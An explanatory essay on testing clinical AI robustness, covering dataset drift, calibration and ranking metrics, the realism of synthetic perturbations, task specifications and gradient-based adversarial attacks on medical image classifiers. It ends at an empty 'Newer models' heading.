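# Adversarial and configuration perturbations as tests of clinical AI robustness

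## Deployed clinical models, drift and perturbation tests

A clinical AI model takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray, laboratory results or a doctor's note, and returns an estimate relevant to their care, most often the probability that they have or will develop a disease. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients and measure its accuracy on other records, usually from the same collection. The hospital that later uses the model replaces scanners, adopts new laboratory tests, admits different patients and updates its software, and any of these can lower the model's accuracy. In perturbation testing, a tester tries to find such problems beforehand by deliberately changing the model's inputs or settings, recording each change and measuring its effect on the output.

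People run perturbation tests to find the worst possible input or to predict how a likely change, such as a new scanner, will affect accuracy. These two aims are easy to confuse. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025) call the corresponding qualities of a model adversarial robustness and natural robustness, respectively.

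### From the scanner to the clinician

A deployed clinical model is one step in a pipeline, with measurement, data transfer and preprocessing before it and a threshold and a display for clinicians after it. Hawkins, Olson and colleagues (2023) describe such a pipeline at the University of California, San Francisco, in *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment*. A scanner sends images in DICOM format to a router. DICOM is the standard format for medical images and stores descriptive tags with the pixels. The router checks these tags against a list of rules. For instance, an image goes to the hip-fracture model only if its tags give the right image type, the study description "PELVIS" and the name of one of several pilot scanners. Software on the receiving server selects the relevant images from the examination, prepares them (by evening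 out intensities, cropping or resampling) and then runs the model. Further code makes the output usable for clinicians. For brain tumours, it computes the tumour's volume, compares it with the patient's baseline, and colours a table cell red if the growth exceeds a threshold of 40 per cent. The radiologist opens the result through a button in the hospital's image viewer.

Something can change at every link. At measurement, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a hip-fracture model that turned out to rely on particular scanner models and technicians. They also mention high-sensitivity troponin assays, blood tests for heart damage whose adoption changed what a detectable level means. In transfer, the weak point is often a label. If the San Francisco radiologists renamed their pelvic study, the router would stop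 forwarding the images, and a working model would receive nothing. Manufacturers also word their image descriptions differently, which, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, complicates the automatic search for the right series. The prostate system in *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* has a radiologist select the series instead, so it depends on that choice.

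Preprocessing faults can be harder to notice. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a routine update to a record system may redefine a variable, so that a predictor keeps its name but carries a different quantity. The supplier may also replace the model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers put the same radiology examination questions to GPT-4, an early large language model, several months apart and got a different answer to 25.5 per cent of them. A hospital that lowered the tumour threshold from 40 to 30 per cent would see more cells marked red even though no tumour had changed. At the final stage, some viewers do not support the formats in which AI results arrive. The reader's habits also matter, as radiologists who relied too heavily on a computer aid for mammography became worse at finding disease.

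*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examined a University of Michigan model that uses patient records to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. Its developers had used a research database that received data between a day and a week after staff entered them. Daily predictions required newer data, so the team built a second feed with a delay of less than eight hours. Differences between the two feeds' data on the same patients accounted for most of the model's modest loss of performance in live use.

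### Drift

Let X stand for the model's input and Y for the correct answer, say 1 for disease and 0 for none. The development data come from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and answer. The patients at deployment come from another, Q(X,Y). Drift is the move from P to Q. It is natural drift if it arises in ordinary care, with nobody trying to fool the model. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

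P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Most of the names for kinds of drift say which of these factors has moved.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (P(X) ≠ Q(X)), but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same (P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X)). Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, where the diagnostic logic is the same for both groups.

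Prevalence shift, also called label shift, means that a disease becomes more or less common, as in an outbreak, while sick and healthy patients each look as they did before (P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y)). Suppose a model developed at a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is used at one where 20 per cent do. The prior odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds rise by the same factor, so a patient whose risk the model correctly estimated at 30 per cent in the old hospital would have a risk of about 49 per cent in the new one.

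In the third kind of shift, the relation between findings and disease changes, so that P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X). A shift in prevalence also alters P(Y|X), as the sepsis arithmetic shows, so the usual names for this third kind, concept shift or relationship shift, are best kept for cases in which the findings come to indicate something else. The University of Michigan Hospital encountered such a shift in April 2020, when it switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by the record-system company Epic. The pandemic had brought in patients whose fevers no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as fevers had before, and the system was raising spurious alerts.

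Acquisition shift is a change in the data caused by a change in how they are measured. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines it using a variable Z, the patient's real anatomy, of which the image X is an imperfect measurement. The anatomy stays the same but the measurement changes, so P(X|Z) ≠ Q(X|Z). In the paper's example, researchers develop a model for outlining brain tumours on a 3-tesla MRI scanner, and a clinic then uses it with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines.

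Authors disagree about how to classify acquisition shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) both count it as a kind of covariate shift. This classification is convenient but not always right. Suppose a new detector renders every chest film a little lighter. Haziness that went with pneumonia on the old machine may now appear in a healthy lung. The same image then carries a different probability of disease, so the condition for covariate shift, P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X), fails although no patient has changed.

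Real drift also usually combines several kinds of shift. In the brain-tumour example, the research patients were mostly older than the clinic's patients, so age and tumour types shift along with the scanner. The right remedy depends on the kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues note that a light correction of the output probabilities often repairs a prevalence shift, but may do serious damage if the images changed instead. Each kind of shift also has to be simulated differently in testing. The same group simulated prevalence shift by resampling a test set until it had the wanted share of disease, and acquisition shift by varying the share of chest X-rays that came from one of two scanners.

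### How performance is measured

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score at which the model issues an alert. ROC-AUC does not depend on a chosen threshold, because it is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

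Average precision evaluates the same ranking using precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It is the mean of the precision values recorded at each patient with the disease, going down the list from the highest score. *An Artificial Neural Network Model for Pediatric Mortality Prediction* explains that the chance level equals the share of positive cases rather than a fixed value. That study prefers precision-based measures for rare outcomes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that such measures mix the quality of the ranking with the prevalence of the disease. This objection matters for studies of drift because average precision can fall at a hospital where the disease is less common, even if the model separates sick from healthy patients as well as before.

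Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent, about 10 in 100 should have the disease. Calibration can change while the ranking of patients stays the same, as a small invented example shows. Eight patients receive scores, and a score of 0.50 or above triggers an alert. A change upstream, perhaps a brighter scanner, then adds 0.10 to every score.

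| Patient | Disease | Score | Alert | Score + 0.10 | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.80 | yes | 0.90 | yes |
| B | yes | 0.62 | yes | 0.72 | yes |
| C | no | 0.55 | yes | 0.65 | yes |
| D | yes | 0.45 | no | 0.55 | yes |
| E | no | 0.42 | no | 0.52 | yes |
| F | no | 0.30 | no | 0.40 | no |
| G | no | 0.20 | no | 0.30 | no |
| H | no | 0.10 | no | 0.20 | no |

Before and after the change, the model correctly ranks 14 of the 15 possible pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, misranking only C and D. ROC-AUC therefore stays at 14/15, or 0.93, and average precision stays at 0.92. But alerts rise from three to five, sensitivity rises from 2/3 to 3/3, and specificity falls from 4/5 to 3/5. The mean score, already above the true disease rate of 0.375, rises from 0.43 to 0.53.

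The same thing happens with real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British cardiovascular risk models that were tested externally on two million patients. Their ROC-AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual risk threshold of 20 per cent, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and the second would select 206, because the second overestimated risk. A tester who reports only ROC-AUC will miss this kind of harm.

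### Three ways to choose a perturbation

Perturbations differ in how the tester chooses them, and the brightness of a chest X-ray will do to show how.

A tester may use an algorithm to search for small changes to an image's pixels that make the model fail. The algorithm tries many changes within a stated perturbation budget (for example, no pixel may move by more than 1 per cent of the grey scale) and keeps whichever makes the model err most. The resulting image is called an adversarial example. The changes may follow no pattern that a scanner could produce, and a person looking at the image may see no difference. A successful search proves that a failing input exists within the budget, but it does not show how often the hospital would encounter one.

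The tester may instead simulate a named cause, such as the variation in exposure between machines, by brightening or darkening the whole of each image by a fixed amount. The tester then measures performance on the full test set at each of several severities. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, tested models for chest X-rays and skin lesions this way, varying brightness, contrast, gamma (a non-linear adjustment of brightness), sharpness and blur at six severities each. ROC-AUC held steady in most cases, but the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold changed, as in the table of eight patients. These rates changed more for convolutional networks, the older type of image model, than for transformers.

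The remaining method is to change a setting and leave the image as it is. The tester changes the intensity normalization, units, threshold or software version, then runs the same patients' images through the old and new configurations. This requires no theory of how scanners behave, and the tester can often make the exact change the hospital is planning rather than simulate it. The difficulty is knowing which of the many settings to test.

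The methods can be combined. For instance, a search over the severity of a simulated change in exposure finds the setting at which the model performs worst, within the range a radiographer would accept. The result is a worst case and does not estimate the loss on an average day.

### External validation, and why testers perturb data at all

Perturbation tests differ from external validation, in which researchers run the unchanged model on real patients from another place, period or setting where it might be used. (Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the development data.) In external validation, the differences between the two groups of patients are real, so nobody has to argue that they could occur, but they are all present at once. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, describe a model for coronary artery disease developed at 18 centres where 31 per cent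 of patients had the disease. Other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44 per cent did. The higher prevalence alone would have made the predicted risks too low, but they were too high overall and too extreme. Overfitting, different patients or different measurements might each explain this, and the comparison alone is not enough to tell which. A perturbation isolates one cause, but it is artificial.

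Models can also perform better on external data. When Islam and colleagues tested one of their models on a different X-ray collection from the one they had developed it on, ROC-AUC rose from about 0.87 to about 0.89 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), although it fell from about 0.87 to about 0.83 for the label "no finding". A tester who only degrades images would probably not have predicted the rise.

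Real data are informative, but the data needed to test a future change usually do not exist yet. Nobody has labelled images from a scanner that the hospital will buy next year, or records from a software version still in development. Waiting for deployment is of limited help because, as Castro and colleagues observe, the data that a model receives in use come without confirmed diagnoses, so even a hospital that monitors its model may not see errors for some time. Perturbation allows testers to reuse existing labels. A patient with a biopsy-proven tumour still has the tumour after a tester blurs the scan. If a perturbation preserves the label in this way and is realistic enough to represent the change in question, developers can use a test set they already own in place of one they cannot yet collect.

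## When a perturbation counts as realistic

"Realistic" has at least four meanings in this field, and a perturbation can meet any one of them and fail another. It may be *physically possible*, in that some scanner, laboratory or clinician could produce the changed data. It may be *label-preserving*, in that the correct clinical answer stays the same. It may have a *known frequency*, in that somebody has counted how often the change happens. Or it may be *predictive*, in that it changes a model's performance in the same way that real drift does.

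### Where the four meanings come apart

The invisible pixel pattern in an adversarial example preserves the label but is not physically possible, because no scanner adds noise tuned to the weaknesses of one model. Poor positioning can easily leave part of the chest outside the frame, and *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the networks that turn medical images into numerical summaries, includes such a crop among its five simulated changes. But a crop can change the label, because if it cuts off the only nodule, the image no longer shows any disease, and a model that finds no nodule has read it correctly.

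Testers also need to know how often a physically possible perturbation occurs. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) provides separate corruptions for each of 12 medical image collections, imitating artefacts that can arise when people acquire and process that kind of image. This makes each corruption credible but does not show how common it is. An artefact that lowers a model's sensitivity by a fifth matters far more if it appears on every third scan than if it appears once in ten years. Testers can make perturbations more realistic by measuring how much real data vary. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) uses a reference library of measured stains to simulate variation in haematoxylin and eosin, the purple and pink dyes that laboratories use on tissue slides. Even so, slides from one clinical cohort often fell outside the library's range.

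A perturbation can predict real-world performance without looking realistic. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using real photographs taken in bad weather and clear photographs with artificial weather added. The models' scores in artificial fog correlated only weakly with their scores in real fog (0.35). Their scores in artificial frost, which is only a picture of frost laid over the photograph, predicted their scores in real fog much better (0.68).

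Conversely, a simulation based on sound physics may be a poor predictor of performance on real data. Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, studied software that corrects MRI scans for head movement. They simulated rotations and shifts of the head between stages of the scan, and also scanned eight volunteers who nodded or turned their heads on instruction. Some methods corrected even the most severe simulated movement almost without error, yet left visible artefacts after severe real movement. The simulation omits, for instance, brain pulsation and the way movement disturbs the magnetic field. For mild movement, Wang and colleagues think simulation may be the better test, because the supposedly still scans used for comparison often contained slight artefacts too.

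### Three measures of predictive validity

Predictive validity is the degree to which performance changes in a stress test match those under the real drift it represents. To measure it, a tester records how much each of several models' performance changes under the simulation (s) and on real data (r). Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) use three measures that suit different purposes in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*.

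Directional agreement is the share of cases in which s and r have the same sign. Mean absolute error is the average distance between them:

MAE = (|s₁ − r₁| + … + |sₙ − rₙ|) / n

Rank correlation measures whether the simulation puts the models in the right order. For Kendall's tau, a common version, the tester looks at every pair of models, counts the pairs that the simulation orders correctly (C) and those that it orders wrongly (D), and divides the difference by the number of pairs:

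τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In a hypothetical example, a tester uses a blur test and a contrast test to try to predict how much ROC-AUC three models will lose when a hospital replaces its scanner. After the replacement, the models lose 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10.

| Model | Real loss | Loss in blur test | Error | Loss in contrast test | Error |
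|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

The blur test has perfect directional agreement and a tau of 1, but its mean absolute error of 0.033 is more than half the average real loss. If the hospital rejects any model that loses more than 0.05, model C passes the blur test and then fails in use. The contrast test would have caught model C and has a smaller mean error, but it puts A and B in the wrong order, so its tau is only 1/3. A buyer choosing between models mainly needs the ranking, whereas a hospital checking whether its one model will remain safe needs the size of the loss.

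Directional agreement is the easiest of the three to achieve, because most corruptions and most real shifts lower performance. It becomes informative when real performance rises, as the ROC-AUC for pleural effusion did when Islam and colleagues moved their model to another X-ray collection. A simulation can also seem realistic by chance when few models are compared, since a random ranking of three models is correct one time in six. Training many versions of a few models helps only partly, because the versions resemble one another, which is why Stammel and colleagues report their correlations without significance tests.

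### Simulated and natural shifts compared

An influential reason for doubting simulated changes comes from research on everyday photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models that classify images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as noise, blur, artificial snow and adversarial examples. Others were natural, meaning unmodified photographs that people had gathered in a different way. Every standard model did worse on one of the natural conditions, a new test set called ImageNetV2 that researchers had built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, than on the original test set.

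More accurate models tend to do better on all such data, so Taori and colleagues first removed the influence of ordinary accuracy. They imagine a model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another whose accuracy falls from 90 to 76 per cent. The latter scores higher on the new data but has lost 14 points rather than 5, and they want a measure that calls the former more robust. They therefore fitted a curve, β, through the results of 78 standard models. It gives the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect of a model with a given accuracy on ordinary data. A model's effective robustness is whatever it achieves beyond that expectation:

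ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the ordinary and the shifted data. Effective robustness to synthetic changes predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 poorly. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

These figures come from averages over many perturbations. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural shifts better, though none did so consistently. Models trained to resist adversarial examples also showed some effective robustness to small differences between neighbouring video frames, but they were usually still less accurate on this test than comparable models without that training. Taori and colleagues thought research on synthetic perturbations was worthwhile in its own right and did not want their results to discourage it. Their study is six years old and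 contains no medical images, so it cannot establish how well any clinical perturbation predicts drift, but it does show that this needs to be checked.

The closest medical counterpart is the work of Stammel and colleagues. For a change of X-ray scanner, the best of their five standard perturbations, a change in sharpness, correlated only weakly with the real changes in performance (tau = 0.13), though images from a generative model did better. However, they applied each perturbation at a single severity and acknowledge that the right severity is hard to choose. A mild change may have no measurable effect, while a strong one may damage the image unrealistically. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark outside medicine, presents evidence that severity can also change how models rank.

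*SURE-VQA* (Kahl, Erkan and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that answers written questions about medical images. It measured how much of its ordinary performance the model kept when the images were blurred, changed in brightness or given added noise, and compared this with two natural shifts. In one, the model was trained on CT and MRI images and tested on X-rays. In the other, it was tested on questions about organ size, which had been left out of its training. The model kept less of its performance under the natural shifts than under medium-strength corruptions. This is good evidence against using a few generic corruptions to measure robustness in general, although it comes from one model and one data set. The comparison is also a little unfair to simulation, because blur isn't meant to imitate the change from MRI to X-ray, and it leaves open whether a simulation of one particular change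 would do better.

Evidence from street scenes challenges the sceptics. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's average score under 15 synthetic corruptions and its score in real bad weather, and they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. But they correlated raw scores, and a better model will probably score higher on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed this effect, so the two findings are compatible. A synthetic test may well identify the model that will do best after a shift, but perhaps only because that model is the best anyway, in which case the ordinary test set would have identified it too.

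### From a passed test to a robust model

Suppose that a model has kept its performance under a set of perturbations. To conclude that it will also keep its performance in the clinic, the tester needs four premises:

1. The perturbations preserved the label.
2. They resemble drift that will actually occur.
3. The model's performance changes under them as it would under that drift.
4. Together, the tests cover the drifts that matter.

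The main objection to label preservation is that a strong perturbation can hide the condition. After a heavy blur, the image may no longer show the patient's hairline fracture, so the original label becomes the wrong standard. A model that still reports the fracture may even be passing for a bad reason, such as relying on an image feature other than the bone. The best reply is to have clinicians read a sample of the perturbed images without seeing the originals. If their readings no longer match the labels, the tester lowers the severity. This takes expert time, but much less than collecting and labelling images from new patients.

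Hospitals know a fair amount about the future changes that a perturbation should resemble. They plan scanner purchases, schedule software updates, and can measure how much their current machines differ from one another. This is a reply to a critic who says that testers choose perturbations because they are easy to program, and that the future is unknown anyway. The reply is weaker for changes that nobody plans, such as the pandemic that disrupted the sepsis alert in Michigan.

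The premise that performance tracks the real change has the least evidence behind it. The correlations are poor, and checking the premise requires labelled data from after the drift, which would make the simulation largely unnecessary. A tester can instead check a perturbation where such data exist and then use it where they do not. If a simulated scanner change reproduced the losses at the last three replacements, the tester has some reason to trust it for the fourth, as long as the new scanner is not too unlike the others. *CRS-Bench* could partly support such a check, because it tests the same networks on simulated changes in image quality and on a real move from one institution's chest X-rays to another's. However, the real move also changes the patients, the imaging protocol and the labelling, so a mismatch would not show which of them the simulation had missed.

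No list of drifts is ever complete. The five perturbations in *CRS-Bench* represent poorer image quality and, as the paper notes, leave out changes in anatomy, disease and population. Real drifts also occur together, and a model that withstands a new scanner and an older population separately may not withstand both at once. Testers can add combinations, but no test can establish that a model is simply "robust". It is better to claim only that the model is robust to the changes on a stated list, and for the hospital to rely on monitoring for everything else.

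### Worst cases, likely cases and real data

People who accept these difficulties still disagree about what to test. Some prefer the worst case, partly because frequencies are so hard to obtain. Subbaswamy and Adams (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, use existing test data to estimate how a model would perform under the most harmful shift of a chosen kind, such as a change in clinical practice while the patient population stays the same. A model that copes with the worst case in a set copes with every other case in it, however common each one is. The street scenes also give this approach a little empirical support, because the score under the worst of the 15 corruptions tracked performance in real bad weather slightly better than the average score did. But the set is hard to choose. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*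 (2022) gives an example in which the worst case without any limits is a clinic that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, and a hospital would learn very little from a model's failure there.

Another approach is to test likely perturbations. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) recommends measuring probabilistic robustness, roughly the chance that a model still answers correctly after a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution. The paper uses natural corruptions and calls this approach more practical than worst-case testing. It suits the aim of predicting performance, and a model does not fail the test because of one very unlikely input. But the resulting probability is only as accurate as the distribution, so the problem of unknown frequencies remains. An average can also hide a rare change that harms every patient it affects.

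The remaining camp trusts only real data from new sites. Kahl and colleagues argue that robustness should be measured on real shifts, with corruptions at most as a complement. According to a review cited in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, most deep learning models did worse on external data, and in almost a quarter of the studies performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one hospital's data are still only a proxy for the next hospital's. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls to test a model at each clinical site before use, because success at one outside site does not guarantee success elsewhere. *From bedside to bench* goes further, arguing that no tool is ever "fully validated", since populations and care keep changing. Taken strictly, then, the demand for real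 data can never be fully met, and a scanner that has not arrived has no data to test on. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* regards tests at several sites as the gold standard but considers synthetic corruptions better than an evaluation at a single site alone.

Likely cases seem the best place to start when predicting drift, provided that testers compare their predictions with real data whenever they get any. Worst-case testing is more justified when somebody has a motive to fool the model or when a single failure would be intolerable.

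### Specifications for particular tasks

To test the likely cases, someone must first decide which cases are likely. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose that developers specify these cases separately for each task. Developers train foundation models, which are large, on broad data and then adapt them to many uses, so a single standard test is unlikely to suit every use.

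Xian and colleagues reviewed the evidence of robustness that developers had offered for over 50 biomedical foundation models, and found none for 31.4 per cent. The most common evidence, offered for 33.3 per cent, was consistent performance on several data sets. They consider this a weak guarantee because it is generally unknown how the data sets relate to one another. Developers had used data from external sites for 9.8 per cent of the models, shifted data for 5.9 per cent and synthetic data for 3.9 per cent. These percentages fit a total of 51 models, in which case 5.9 per cent would be three.

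Xian and colleagues propose a specification that lists priorities for one task. Whoever writes it has to identify how the data may degrade and which measure of performance needs protection. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers save effort by concentrating on the most important scenarios. Xian and colleagues contrast it with tests that allow any change within a set distance, such as a number of edits to a text or a Euclidean distance between two images. A few random characters in a patient's record would satisfy a limit on edits, but a typing error or a distracting medical detail is more likely to occur. The approaches overlap, since a typing error is also a small edit.

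One of their two examples is a chatbot that helps patients request over-the-counter medicines. Its specification covers conversations of up to 12 turns, specialist vocabulary, including major manufacturers' products, and incomplete information about the patient. It also covers drug combinations and dosage limits, harmful interactions, the patient's history and stock availability. The chatbot must refuse to supply prescription drugs and must cope with paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant requests and drugs that do not exist.

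The other example is an assistant that drafts radiology reports from MRI scans. Developers would test it in conversations of up to 15 turns, with comparisons of up to five images, and on data from the four leading scanner manufacturers. They would vary the acquisition mode, contrast, cropping and resolution, and add common artefacts. The tests would also cover the major organs, specialist vocabulary, the spatial relations of anatomy and the order in which signs of disease appear. Like the chatbot, the assistant has to handle paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant requests. It also has to handle images that are not MRI scans.

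Both systems may sometimes decline to answer. For example, the assistant may refuse to read a scan of very poor quality. This is sensible when a perturbation destroys the label, because the correct output for a scan nobody could read is to report that it is unreadable.

The proposal helps with two of the four premises by making coverage explicit and tying each perturbation to a task. It does not establish that performance under a listed change will match performance under the real one. Both examples are hypothetical, and neither includes a pass mark. Xian and colleagues want the research community to endorse such specifications and regulators to use them to set quantitative thresholds. Until then, a hospital that adopted the MRI list would know which manufacturers' scanners to test, but would have to decide for itself what loss of accuracy to accept on each.

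## Worst-case changes to the input

A specification like those of Xian and colleagues requires someone to list in advance how scanners, patients or staff might change the data. Other tests don't need this list because they allow any change within a set distance of the original input and search for the most harmful one.

### How the search works

The tester first needs a number for how wrong the model is. Developers already have one, the loss, which they minimise in training. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Let x be the image, y the correct answer, f the model, ℓ the loss and δ the change to the image. The search, as Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, define it, is then:

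maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget and the norm ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Most studies use the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Under this norm, a budget of 1/255 lets every pixel change by up to one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. Some studies use the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), which allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest hardly change.

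Nobody can try every permitted change, because even with three choices per pixel (up, down or unchanged), an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 3 to the power of 50,176 possible combinations. The search therefore follows the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. Neural network training software can compute the gradient for all the pixels in one backward pass through the model.

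The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It brightens a pixel by ε where the slope is positive and darkens it by ε where the slope is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

If the model's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, this would be the exact worst case. In a neural network the slopes change as the image changes, so the direction that looks worst at the start may not be the worst further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the slopes after each one:

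xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ), y)))

The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. The search usually starts at a random point within the limit. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of size ε/10.

Both methods need the gradient, and therefore access to the model's internal weights, known as white-box access. An attacker without the weights can use a black-box attack. The attacker can train a substitute model for the same task, run the search on it and hope that the resulting image also causes an error in the target model. The attacker can also estimate the gradient by sending the target many slightly different images and comparing its scores. A developer can run a white-box search on its own model, but a hospital that bought the model can usually run only a black-box attack.

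### Why a searched pattern does more than noise

A linear model shows where the power of the search comes from. Suppose that a model multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. No pixel may change by more than 1/255. The worst pattern raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one, so all the contributions have the same sign:

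50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by 1/255. The contributions are as large as before, but about half of them are positive and half negative, and they largely cancel. The average shift is zero. Because the variances of independent contributions add up, the standard deviation of the total is

√50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 224 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.009

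With n pixels, the aligned contributions grow in proportion to n and the random ones in proportion to √n, so their ratio is √n, here 224. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of disease, the worst pattern raises a predicted risk of 20 per cent to 64 per cent, while a typical random pattern moves it by little more than 0.1 percentage points. For random patterns to change the score with a standard deviation of 1.97, each pixel would have to move by 224/255, most of the way from black to white.

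Drift that changes each pixel independently, such as sensor noise, will therefore practically never produce the worst pattern or anything close to it. But a new detector may brighten all the pixels together, and then the effects cancel less completely. If 55 per cent of the weights are positive and 45 per cent negative, brightening every pixel by 1/255 moves the score by 0.20, which is a tenth of the worst case but about 22 times the standard deviation of the changes in score caused by random pixel changes.

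### The first medical tests

Two early studies showed that such searches work on medical images. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built one classifier for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina) serious enough to refer, one for pneumothorax (air around the lung) on chest X-rays, and one for melanoma on close-up photographs of skin. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to each task. They ran PGD for 20 steps with a maximum-norm budget of 0.02. For the black-box attacks, they searched on a separately trained network of the same design. Ma and colleagues used the same three tasks and type of network, and varied the budget from 0.2/255 to 5/255.

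| Percentage of images classified correctly | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, unaltered images | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD with access to the weights | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD without access | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, unaltered images | 91.0 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| FGSM, budget 1/255 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 30.0 |
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

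In the 2018 study, white-box PGD reduced ROC-AUC to 0.000, so every patient with the disease scored lower than every patient without it. The networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100 per cent. Finlayson and colleagues then optimised a visible patch over the whole training set so that it would work on any image. A patch made with access to the weights reduced accuracy to below 1 per cent on all three tasks. As a control, they pasted in patches of the same size cut from the images that the model had classified most confidently. Accuracy with these was between 67.5 and 92.1 per cent, so covering part of the image does not explain the drop to below 1 per cent.

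Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. Their attacks generally succeeded with a perturbation budget below 1/255, whereas attacks on ImageNet photographs had often needed more than 8/255. The comparison is uneven because the ImageNet figure came from another paper's targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer out of a great many, while their own attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. Their plots of the loss around example images are better evidence, because the loss rose much more steeply around the medical images. They attribute this mainly to networks that are too large for simple medical tasks. Their results support the claim that these networks were very easy to attack, but leave uncertain how much easier they were to attack than a comparable network for photographs.

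The attacks were also easy to detect. Ma and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell attacked images from ordinary ones using the values in one of the network's last layers, and it achieved a ROC-AUC above 0.98 for every attack on every task. A detector trained only on FGSM images also recognised the other attacks on retinal images and chest X-rays without error. The attacks had disturbed regions far from the disease, which made the internal values stand out. However, they were designed only to fool the diagnostic model, and an attacker who knew of the detector could include it in the loss. The researchers also suggest that changes confined to the diseased region might leave internal values that look normal.

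### Newer models

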